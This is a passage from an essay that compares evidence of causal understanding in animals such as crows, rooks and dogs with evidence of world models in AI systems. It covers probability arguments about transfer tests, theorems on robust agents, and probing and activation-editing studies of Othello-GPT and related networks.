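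| 7. Delete the concept and see whether the rest is enough | Things that blow about are easy to lift; things that are easy to lift bring food; so touch the moving one |

The argument still works after step 7, so the result doesn't require a concept of weight. "Effort-to-lift" is one of the first-order representations that Povinelli grants to chimpanzees, so he would readily grant it to a crow. Henley (2020) applied the method to this experiment in *Do New Caledonian Crows Represent &lt;weight&gt;?*, and Povinelli recommends the analysis to sceptics.

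However, the crow in step 7 still connects how an object moves with how it would feel to lift, and combines this with what it learned about the dispenser. A simple link between a cue and a reward can't explain this, unless the crows learned during the test that choosing the moving (or still) object brought a reward. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the crow has something more than learned contingencies (contrast a), even if it doesn't show whether the crow represents an unobservable cause (contrast b).

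### Evidence that favours without proving

The Asymmetric Dependency Problem shows that a first-order animal could pass. But a result that two hypotheses both allow can still support the one that makes it more likely. Clever Hans's right answers were no evidence of arithmetic when the questioner knew the sum, because he was equally likely to give them whether he was calculating or reading the questioner's cues. In most transfer tests, the competing hypotheses don't make success equally likely.

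Suppose an animal with a causal model would pass any one of five independent transfer tests with probability 0.9, while an animal with a cue-based rule would pass each with probability 0.5. If the animal passes all five, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.5^5}=\frac{0.590}{0.031}\approx 19$$

The five passes favour the causal model by about 19 to 1, although neither animal was certain to pass or fail. Someone who previously thought the causal model was a tenth as likely as the rule should now think it is almost twice as likely.

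This result depends on the tests being independent. Suppose instead that all five share a visible cue, and there is an even chance that the animal's rule uses it. If it does, the animal passes every test, and otherwise it fails. The chance of five passes is then 0.5 rather than 0.031, and the evidence favours the causal model by only 1.2 to 1. In a real example, the tamarins chose correctly with cloth of every colour and shape, but avoiding gaps would have solved almost all of those tests.

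Povinelli's use of failures also relies on comparing probabilities. He thinks a consistent pattern of failed transfers might show that chimpanzees lack a concept of weight, although successes can't show that they have it. But if an animal without the concept is more likely to fail than one with it, an animal with the concept must be more likely to pass, because the chances of passing and failing add up to 1. A pass is therefore some evidence that the animal has the concept.

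A pass may count for very little, though. If an animal with the concept passes 99 per cent of the time and one without it 90 per cent, each pass favours the concept by only 1.1 to 1. Each failure counts against it by 10 to 1, so offsetting one failure takes about two dozen independent passes. The best way to understand Povinelli's asymmetry is that success on tests that first-order animals find easy is nearly worthless as evidence of anything more.

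### What refitting costs

Povinelli doesn't put his case in probabilities, but his method implies a reply to the figure of 19 to 1. Step 7 accepts any first-order rule that explains the result, including one thought of afterwards. If an animal passes all five tests, one can look for a rule that would also have passed each with probability 0.9. With such a rule, the ratio is 1 and the passes favour neither side.

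The trouble is that nobody knew beforehand that the animal had this rule. Suppose it might equally well have had any of 20 rules, only one of which passes each test with probability 0.9, while the others pass with probability 0.5. The chance of five passes from a first-order animal is the average over all 20:

$$\frac{1}{20}\times 0.590+\frac{19}{20}\times 0.031\approx 0.059$$

The evidence still favours the causal model by about 10 to 1. That falls to 1.9 to 1 if ten of the 20 rules would do well, and to 1 to 1 if all of them would. Refitting therefore weakens the rule-based explanation only a little when the animal's history would probably have taught it the rule, as with a crow that has spent its life lifting things, but much more when the rule connects things the animal has never encountered together.

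A rule revised to fit one result can also be tested against new ones. The rule "avoid the trap with the disc at the bottom" failed when one rook solved all four designs of the two-trap tube. Its replacement, "move the food where it has a clear way out", predicts that she would fail if the way out were hidden. If each new success requires another revision, the first-order account becomes less credible, even though a new rule can always be found to fit the results.

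Supporters of the causal model have to defend their 0.9 in the same way. Povinelli points to the sound-based task of Civelek and colleagues, which both chimpanzees and three-year-old children failed. The team suggested that its training might not have given the chimpanzees the knowledge they needed. That may be true, but if supporters excuse every failure this way, the causal hypothesis no longer predicts success with probability 0.9.

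The reply is strongest when the tests look nothing alike. An animal with a single idea of force could apply it to ropes, falling branches and shoves, whereas a first-order animal might have to learn about each separately. Evidence from animals is also thinnest here, because most transfer tests use one apparatus or close variants of it.

### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what must be true of an agent that keeps choosing well however its environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes:

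$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of variable $i$ and $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are the values of its direct causes. If someone forces a variable to a certain value, that variable's factor drops out and the others stay the same. The network therefore predicts the effects of interventions as well as which things tend to occur together.

The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its policy gives the decision for each observation, and its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. The environment changes through local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing or reversing its value. A mixture of interventions applies one of them at random.

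The theorem rests on two main assumptions about the task. The first is that the decision affects the payoff directly, without changing anything else in the environment that affects the payoff. The second is that no single policy is best in every environment, since an agent could otherwise use that policy everywhere and would have nothing to learn.

Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions, $\pi_\sigma$ the agent's policy under intervention $\sigma$, $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best policy and $U$ the payoff. Suppose the agent's regret never exceeds $\delta$:

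$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma$$

Then, for almost all environments, the policies determine an approximate causal model whose probabilities $P'$ satisfy

$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

The error $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. A perfect agent's choices reveal all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence the payoff. If the agent has some regret, its choices may not reveal weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

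"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might change how much the payoff varies without changing its average. The best choice would then stay the same, so the agent's behaviour would reveal nothing about that variable.

### Reading a model from an agent's bets

The proof shows how to recover the model. Suppose a lever is down 60 per cent of the time, and a gate is open 80 per cent of the time when the lever is down and 30 per cent of the time when the lever is up. Either the lever opens the gate or the gate moves the lever, and you can't tell which by watching them. An agent that sees neither must guess whether the gate is open, and wins a point if it is right.

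The experimenter forces the lever down. With probability $1-q$ the experimenter also forces the gate shut, and the agent knows $q$. If $p$ is the chance that the gate is open when only the lever is forced, the overall chance that it is open is $qp$. A perfect agent bets on "open" when $qp$ is more than one half, so it switches its bet at

$$q^*=\frac{1}{2p}$$

If the lever opens the gate, $p$ is 0.8 and the agent switches at 0.625. If the gate drags the lever, forcing the lever has no effect on the gate, so $p$ is 0.6 and the agent switches at about 0.83. At $q=0.7$, the agent makes opposite bets in the two cases.

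The experimenter can try many values of $q$ to find the switching point, and then calculate $p$. Next, the experimenter forces the lever up. If the lever opens the gate, $p$ is now only 0.3, so the agent would bet on "shut" at every value of $q$. To get a switching point, the experimenter forces the gate open instead of shut, again with probability $1-q$. The agent now switches at $q=1/(2(1-p))$, which is about 0.71 when $p$ is 0.3. The difference between 0.8 and 0.3 shows that the lever affects the gate. If the experimenter then leaves the lever alone, the agent's bets imply that the gate is open 60 per cent of the time. The lever must therefore be down 60 per cent of the time, which completes the model using only the agent's bets on the gate.

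For longer chains of causes, the proof starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly and works backwards. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how the accuracy of the recovered model depends on the agent's regret. The experimenter needs to know the payoff function and the list of variables beforehand.

### What the theorem leaves open

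Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone with the policy could work out the model. They say the agent must have "learned" a causal model, but it need not contain a separate part that stands for the lever or the gate. In Povinelli's terms, their result is functional, and the representational claim needs further evidence.

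For example, a huge table of decisions would satisfy the theorem. If the experimenter can leave each of ten two-valued variables alone, reverse it or fix it at either value, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations before any mixing. A table could list a good decision for each combination and cover the mixtures approximately with a fine enough grid. Animals and practical networks are unlikely to work this way because such a table would be too hard to store and learn, but the theorem doesn't consider that difficulty.

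No finite test can confirm that an agent meets the theorem's condition either, because the regret bound has to hold for every mixture of interventions and an experimenter can only sample some of them. Good average performance can also hide serious failures. The chess network made legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time, yet lost to a directed search in nearly every game. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller range of changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though not the full model.

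The theorem does limit refitting. If someone revised a cue-based rule until it handled every change the theorem covers, the rule would contain all the information in the causal model. One could still call it first-order, but it would no longer be an alternative to having a causal model in this sense.

This helps with contrast (a) much more than with (b). For the two-trap tube, the variables might be the positions of the discs, the plugs and the food, all of which a rook can see. A rook that coped with every change to them would have a causal model even if it had no idea of force. The theorem allows variables that the agent can't observe, and force could be one. But an agent could treat the pull of a rope and the push of a branch as two unrelated hidden variables, and the theorem wouldn't require it to recognise them as the same kind of thing.

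### Agents with many goals

An animal that rakes food past a hole changes its environment by acting, so the 2024 theorem covers it only if we treat the whole attempt as a single choice. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper. According to that paper's title, the result holds "even under mediation", that is, when decisions affect the payoff by changing the environment.

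In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and two colleagues vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) summarises their result: if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that require many steps, one can construct an approximate model of its environment from the actions it chooses. The original proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other.

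An agent's choices between goals can reveal the probability it is acting on. Suppose an agent may pull a lever ten times and must first choose a goal, either "the gate opens at least $k$ times" or "the gate opens fewer than $k$ times". If a good agent chooses the first goal when $k$ is 8 and the second when $k$ is 9, it must be acting on a chance of between about 0.74 and 0.84 that each pull opens the gate. With 100 pulls, the same method would narrow the range to about one percentage point, which is why the result needs agents that can pursue long goals.

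The 2026 paper extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents already provide enough information for a model. But these results share the main limitation of the 2024 theorem. They show what an observer could work out from an agent's choices, and only if the agent is known to be competent across the whole range of goals.

### Predicting an agent from one environment

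In real tests, researchers usually observe an agent in a few conditions and try to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far this is possible. They assume that the agent acts as if guided by a causal model, just as a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, but they make no claim about the agent's internal workings. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it was trained.

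Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. The AI must then choose for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under two possible internal models.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
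| With the second drug, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything in the training environment, including how outcomes vary with blood pressure. They make different predictions about how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond if their blood pressure improved, which nobody has observed. For the new patients, an AI with model A would choose treatment 1 and one with model B would choose treatment 0. However long we watched an AI in the training environment, we could not tell which treatment it would choose for them.

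Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In a simple case like this one, where the agent has no other information about the patient, their condition for ruling out decision $d^*$ reduces to finding an alternative $d$ for which

$$P_d(z,\text{good})+P_{d^*}(z,\text{bad})>1$$

Here $z$ is the condition that the change imposes, and both probabilities come from the training environment. For the medical AI, the left side is $0.4+0.2=0.6$ for ruling out treatment 0, and lower still for treatment 1. If $z$ occurred in no more than half of training cases under either decision, the sum could never exceed 1, so the observer could not rule out either decision. Suppose instead that $z$ occurred in 90 per cent of cases under each decision, and that when it did, $d$ succeeded 90 per cent of the time and $d^*$ failed 40 per cent of the time. The sum would then be $0.81+0.36=1.17$,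 and the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose $d^*$.

This is a problem for anyone trying to predict behaviour under unusual conditions, which is often the purpose of a safety test. For the same reason, the rooks' success on the first two tube designs was a poor guide to how they would do on the next two, because several rules fitted what they had done so far. Further assumptions, such as that the agent's model is simple or resembles our own, can narrow the possibilities, but the behaviour itself doesn't justify them. Bellot and colleagues conclude that predicting AI systems safely will require work on designing their world models and inferring what those models contain.

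## Looking inside the network

Two agents can behave the same way in every situation tested and still work differently. An experimenter studying an animal can do little except test more situations, but researchers studying a neural network can read every activation, change any of them, and rerun the network from exactly the same starting point. The best-known attempt to find a world model this way is a series of studies of Othello-GPT that began in 2022.

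### A network that has only seen lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A player puts down a disc to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal. To tell which moves are legal, you have to know the colours of discs all over the board, and a single move can change many of them.

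In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Each playable square had its own token, but the network got no information about what the tokens stood for. It had to learn from the lists alone that certain squares are neighbours and that discs change colour. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. After training on the random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

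To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that begin with one of Othello's four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences that weren't in its training data. This rules out memorisation of whole games, but not shortcuts that give legal moves in nearly every position, as random play does in very tall Connect-4.

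### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues therefore looked for a representation of the board inside the network. At any point in a game, each layer has 512 activations for the latest move, and the researchers knew from the rules what the board looked like. They trained probes to predict from those 512 numbers whether a given square was black, white or empty, then tested the probes on positions they had held back.

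The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each possible answer $c$ it has a list of weights $w_c$, and it chooses the answer with the highest weighted sum of the activations $x$:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\; w_c\cdot x$$

Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained copy of the network. A slightly more powerful probe, itself a tiny neural network, was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares in the best layer, or roughly one square per board. On the untrained copy, it was still wrong about 26 per cent of squares.

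A probe can do better on an untrained network than always answering "empty", which would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Random weights scramble the list of moves without destroying it, so the probe can still recover which squares the players have used. Its accuracy on the untrained network shows how much of a probe's success requires no learning by the network.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represented the board in a simpler form. They used a linear probe to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and in the best layer it classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Their linear probe for whether a disc was black or white never got above 75 per cent.

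A person can convert one question into the other by remembering whose turn it is. But "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a probe's fixed weights can't switch meaning from move to move. The black-and-white probe had probably learned little more than how to recognise empty squares. Squares were empty about 53 per cent of the time, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

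*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a re-scoring of published probe results, supports this. It reports that disc placement alone explains the accuracy of the linear black-and-white probe. For "mine" and "yours", the linear probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between a baseline based only on disc placement and a perfect score.

Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that Othello-GPT barely tracks the board. Testing for black and white hid what the network had learned, much as using a moving container hid what dogs know about objects out of sight.

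### Changing the board

The network might still not use the information that a probe can read. To find out, Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its calculation, altered its activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as white instead of black, and then let the calculation continue. If the network used this encoding, its predictions should fit the altered board and not the real one.

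They made the change in small steps, each of the form

$$x'=x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of the board, $B'$ is the altered board, $L$ measures the mismatch between them, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. After a single edit, the next layer would partly restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

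The researchers compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's highest-ranked predictions, counting both wrong inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, so the edited network got about one move wrong in every 17 positions.

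Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The edited network averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without an edit. An experimenter who could only feed the network legal games could not have run this test. The result is also hard to explain as stored responses to familiar sequences, because no legal sequence leads to these boards.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single fixed vector in each layer:

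$$x'=x+\alpha\,w_{\text{mine}}$$

This turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, with 0.10 errors on average. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc and left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

Li and colleagues also altered squares one at a time to see which ones mattered for the network's top prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. The edits therefore probably did not work by disturbing the network in some general way.

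The edits avoid one premise of Povinelli's Asymmetric Dependency Problem, that every experiment presents its problem through things the subject can perceive. The list of moves stayed the same while the encoded board changed, so the new predictions can't have been a response to a difference in the input. No choice of apparatus can rule out such a response. The edits don't answer his whole argument, because researchers still have to decide what the edited activations represent.

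### Is the board in the network or in the probe?

A probe may itself compute some of what it appears to find in a network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the moves in a game of Othello, together with the fixed rules, determine a unique board. A powerful enough probe could therefore learn the rules and compute the board from the list of moves alone. It would be like Clever Hans's questioner, who supplied the answers that people credited to the horse.

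One control is to train the same probe on random labels. A researcher might toss a coin for each of the 60 playable squares, then train the probe to predict the result for the square of the latest move. The network was never trained to encode the coin tosses, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If the probe does much better on the real board than on the coin tosses, its success on the board is less likely to be due to the probe's own learning.

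The opposite mistake is to credit the network with using information it ignores. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows how misleading a probe's accuracy can be. It compares ordinary linear probes with probes trained with a penalty on large weights. In the language model Llama-2-7B, edits based on the ordinary probe left the intervention error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. The best penalised probe reduced it to 7.1.

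In that case, the usual precaution of testing on new data would have caught the problem, because the ordinary probe did worse there than the penalised one. But in a second test, based on a random process with hidden states, the ordinary probe was about ten times more accurate than the penalised one even on new data, and edits based on it still had virtually no effect. A probe can evidently pick up information that isn't used in the network's later calculations, and only an intervention will reveal this.

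An intervention needs a control too, because almost any large disturbance may change a network's output. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) includes a control in a test on a network that produces taxi routes. The researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. They brought the taxi to the first intersection, then subtracted the activation pattern for that intersection and added the pattern for the second. If the network used this encoding of position, it should choose the move that would reach the destination from the second intersection.

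It did so in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections and none when they made no edit. Directions taken from probes worked in 59 per cent of cases at best. An investigator who used only the probe directions would have underestimated how much the network uses its position.

Each of these controls has a rough counterpart in animal research.

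| Possible mistake | Control on a network | Nearest counterpart with animals |
|---|---|---|
| The network's training added nothing | Probe an untrained copy | Test newcomers, such as the eight crows that had never seen the trap tube |
| The probe supplies the answer | Train the probe on random labels | Use a questioner who doesn't know the sum, as with Clever Hans |
| The network ignores the information | Edit the activations and check the output | None in a behavioural experiment, which can change only what the animal perceives |
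| Any disturbance would have the same effect | Make a random edit of the same kind | Change something irrelevant, such as the blue rim on the crows' tube |

The matches aren't exact. Crows new to a task have still evolved and grown up among solid objects, whereas an untrained network has learned nothing. Using a questioner who doesn't know the sum prevents the questioner from helping the horse, while random labels only let researchers measure how much a probe could help.

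The main evidence against a causal role for the board comes from chess. Balogh and Jelasity found that the boards their probe read from the networks had little to do with the networks' choice of moves. They tested the networks against an opponent that picked moves to make the probe misread the board. This opponent won 54.1 per cent of the time against the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games, less often than an opponent that moved at random. Training networks both to predict moves and to encode the board hardly made them more reliable.

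Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which change in the last layer's activations would most improve the probe's reading of the board, and which would most improve the prediction of the next move. The directions of these two changes were almost at right angles in all 24 networks. They conclude that reading the board and choosing a move rely on separate parts of the activations.

However, their probes read only the last layer. A network could use the board in its middle layers to work out which moves are legal. By the last layer it would need only the list of moves, and any trace of the board would just be left over from earlier layers. In Othello-GPT, edits worked best when they started in the middle of the network. The chess results therefore show that the last layer's copy of the board matters little for the output, but not whether an earlier copy matters.

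### A board assembled from local rules

A person can follow a game of Othello by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game. Each update would depend on the one before, so the network would need about 60 layers. It has eight, so it must compute the board in some other way.

A 2024 re-analysis suggested that the network uses many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes one, carried out by a single neuron: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, since a disc placed at the end of a row may well have captured the discs next to it. When it is wrong, later layers have to correct it. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule anywhere else on the board.

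Neurons in later layers respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. When the researchers switched off such a neuron, the predicted probability of that move usually fell, though only by 1.5 percentage points on average. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a bag of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out a single compact procedure alongside them. The 2025 study automates their search by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the squares and the latest move.

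Vafa and colleagues cite the 2024 finding as evidence of heuristics "rather than a coherent world model". Whether the two exclude each other depends on what a world model has to be. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes that a network uses a world model if its calculation passes through a representation of the world's state. In symbols, the network's output for an input $x$ is

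$$f(x)=g(m(x))$$

where $m$ computes the state from the input and $g$ computes the output from that state. The example is a robot vacuum cleaner that works out its place on a floor plan from a camera image, then uses only that place to decide how to move.

This definition does not restrict how $m$ works, so many clumsy rules that together produce the right board would satisfy it, just as one elegant procedure would. The paper also requires that the representation not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Without such a condition, the list of moves would itself count as a world model, because anyone who knows the rules of the game can reconstruct the board from it.

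On this definition, the local rules are compatible with a world model. The bigger difficulty is that the network doesn't always work out the board before it works out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the complete board first became readable with the layer at which the legal moves first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and more often as the game went on. This still happened when the researchers required only 90 per cent of the board to be readable, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

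When few squares are empty, a simpler clue may be enough, such as whether the player's own discs surround an empty square. But editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network therefore seems to use the board alongside some shortcuts. The effect of the edits is good evidence on contrast (a), since surface correlations alone wouldn't explain it. Such a network might still fail in rare positions, because local rules and shortcuts are most likely to go wrong there.

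### More networks and more games

All of this evidence came from small networks of one design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent, far above the less than 0.2 per cent expected if each move independently had the earlier error rate.

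Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' activations with one another instead of relying on probes. They looked for the mapping that best aligned one model's activations with another's, then measured how similar the two sets were. The similarities they list range from about 69 to 97 per cent. They regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided that the models had learned to represent the board.

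It is weaker evidence, because the comparison doesn't involve the board. Two networks trained on the same games could resemble each other because both encode the latest move or the stage of the game. The similarities also come from models trained on only 20,000 games. BART and Mistral reached 97.2 per cent similarity on random games, but about a third of their top predictions were illegal after that much training, so what they shared wasn't an accurate grasp of the rules.

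*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) shows why such comparisons need a baseline. Even for random sets of directions, rotating one set to fit the other as well as possible gave a similarity of 0.68. The study trained networks on pairs of games that share a board but differ in their rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost trapped discs, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board.

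The networks encoded the board in much the same way for both games in a pair, so the encoding was not tied to a single set of rules. Chawla and colleagues used the directions that a probe had learned from ordinary Othello to edit a network's encoding of the board in a variant, and this worked almost as well as using the variant's own probe.

They also paired Othello with a copy in which every square had a different token. The directions for the same square in the two games were no more alike than random ones, with a similarity of 0.03, but a rotation raised the similarity to 0.98. When the researchers applied a rotation to the network's activations during an ordinary game, the network correctly predicted moves in the renamed game. They conclude that the network had learned an abstract structure independent of the tokens.

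But the researchers supplied the rotation. The network seems to have had two encodings with the same shape, one for each set of tokens. That falls short of a higher-order representation in Povinelli's sense, because the network shared an encoding across games only when they used the same tokens.

### How hidden is the board?

The board is hidden from Othello-GPT in a weaker sense than force is hidden from an ape, because the moves determine what is on every square. It is more like food that an ape has watched someone hide. The ape can't see the food, but what it saw determines where the food is.

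*MetaOthello* contains a better candidate for a hidden cause, namely which game is being played. Early in a game, the same moves can be legal under two sets of rules and yet lead to different boards. The best prediction is then a mixture:

$$P(x\mid s)=\sum_g P(g\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[x\in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}$$

Here $P(g\mid s)$ is the probability of game $g$ after the moves $s$, and $V(s,g)$ is the set of legal next moves in that game. The fraction divides the probability equally among the legal moves and gives none to illegal ones.

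Chawla and colleagues found a group of components in the middle layers that represents which game is being played. They could make the network apply either set of rules to the same ambiguous opening by changing these components' activity, while a matched control edit had no such effect. The network had evidently inferred which game it was, even though the moves so far did not settle it.

This goes further towards contrast (b) than the board does, but not very far, because the variable only chooses between two sets of rules on one kind of board. None of the Othello studies tests whether a network can use one hidden variable across situations that look nothing alike, as an idea of force would require.

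### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that examining a system's internals can't settle questions about its mental states without studies of its behaviour in many settings. Their main target is research that looks inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions. On one proposal they discuss, an internal state counts as a belief if it is usually accurate, fits with the system's other beliefs, appears across many subjects and guides what the system does.

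They object that other states could meet the same conditions. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent, without believing it. This acceptance can be true, fit with other things the lawyer accepts and guide what the lawyer says. Telling it from a belief requires changing the circumstances, because an acceptance may change when only the practical stakes do, but a belief should not. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained on true and false sentences could tell the two apart.

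The opposing case starts from researchers' access to the inside of a network. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein, who concede that behavioural evidence about language models is more limited than evidence about people, but add that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Researchers might use this access to distinguish systems that behave alike, such as medical AIs that make the same choices throughout training but would make different choices from one another for patients on a second drug.

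Perfect access means only that researchers can read all the numbers. They still have to find out what the numbers mean. In Othello, they knew the rules, so they knew which 64 squares to look for and which moves should follow from each edit. Even so, they first looked for the wrong pair of categories. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of what to look for or what should happen after an edit.

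The Othello experiments also depended on behaviour more than the phrase "internal access" suggests. An edit to the network's representation of the board counted as evidence only because the predicted moves changed in the right way. Friedman and Duede's criticism therefore applies much more to probes than to interventions. Their examples also don't establish their claim that internal methods play the smaller role. Researchers tested one probe for truth on more kinds of sentence and discovered that it failed on those containing "not". They could similarly vary the practical stakes while recording activations.

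### Recording from animals

Friedman and Duede take their argument from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2017. One example is weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Researchers mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish.

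The experimenters later watched the fish hunting and realised that signals across the whole body mostly come from other fish, while prey affects only a small area. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism. The earlier recordings had been accurate, but those experiments missed the mechanism because they used the wrong kind of signal.

This example concerns sensing rather than physical causation, but it suggests a way to study an animal's idea of weight. Suppose researchers found brain activity that increased with the weight of whatever an ape lifted. Like a successful probe, this finding would not show on its own that the activity played any part in the ape's choices. The activity might also track the effort of lifting, which is Povinelli's first-order alternative. The researchers would need a case where weight and effort differ, such as a heavy box that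 a counterweight makes easy to lift. They would also need to test whether altering the activity changed what the ape did with the box.

Such an experiment would be far harder on an ape than on a network. Electrodes reach only a small share of the brain's neurons, and the ape learns from each trial, so researchers can't repeat a trial from the same starting point. Researchers could train a network to predict the motion of ropes, falling objects and colliding balls, look for an encoding of force in the rope scenes, and use it to edit the network's processing of the collision scenes. If the network then predicted that the balls would move as though pushed harder, and random edits had no such effect, that would be better evidence on contrast (b) than any of the Othello results.

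## What failures show, and how humans do on the same tests

Much of the evidence against causal understanding in animals and networks consists of failures. Six of seven rooks failed the last two designs of the two-trap tube, and the orbit network failed to produce Newton's law. But a subject can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with too many nested clauses because of limited memory rather than poor grammar. By contrast, an English speaker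 who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in the language.

Success can mislead too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. It argues that researchers explain away language models' good scores but almost never their bad ones. Some extra suspicion of good scores may be reasonable, since a model's training data can contain the answers to a test, which is rarely a concern with crows. But that doesn't justify taking every failure at face value.

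Babies drop their toys without seeming to care where they land. They may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. To test this, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they "knew about gravity all along". That goes too far on contrast (b), because expecting unsupported things to fall is a first-order representation in Povinelli's sense, and Povinelli would accept that a chimpanzee has it.

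### What an excuse has to predict

The dogs that failed to follow hidden food did so because the moving container distracted them. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Müller et al. which, according to its title, found that such a device also made dogs worse at *visible* displacement tasks. In those tasks the dog can watch the object go to its new place, so if the container still causes trouble, the difficulty doesn't come from having to track something out of sight.

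That result doesn't settle the matter, because a dog could be both distracted by containers and unable to track hidden objects. The table shows what three kinds of dog should do.

| Test | Can track hidden objects, but container distracts it | Can't track them, container doesn't distract it | Can't track them, and container distracts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden move, with container | Fails | Fails | Fails |
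| Visible move, with container | Does worse than without it | Does as well as without it | Does worse than without it |
| Hidden move, no container | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The early experiments used only the first test, which can't distinguish the three dogs. The 2014 result is evidence against the second dog. Only a test of hidden objects without the container can distinguish the first dog from the third. According to Voudouris and colleagues, later studies with several independent measures favoured the first.

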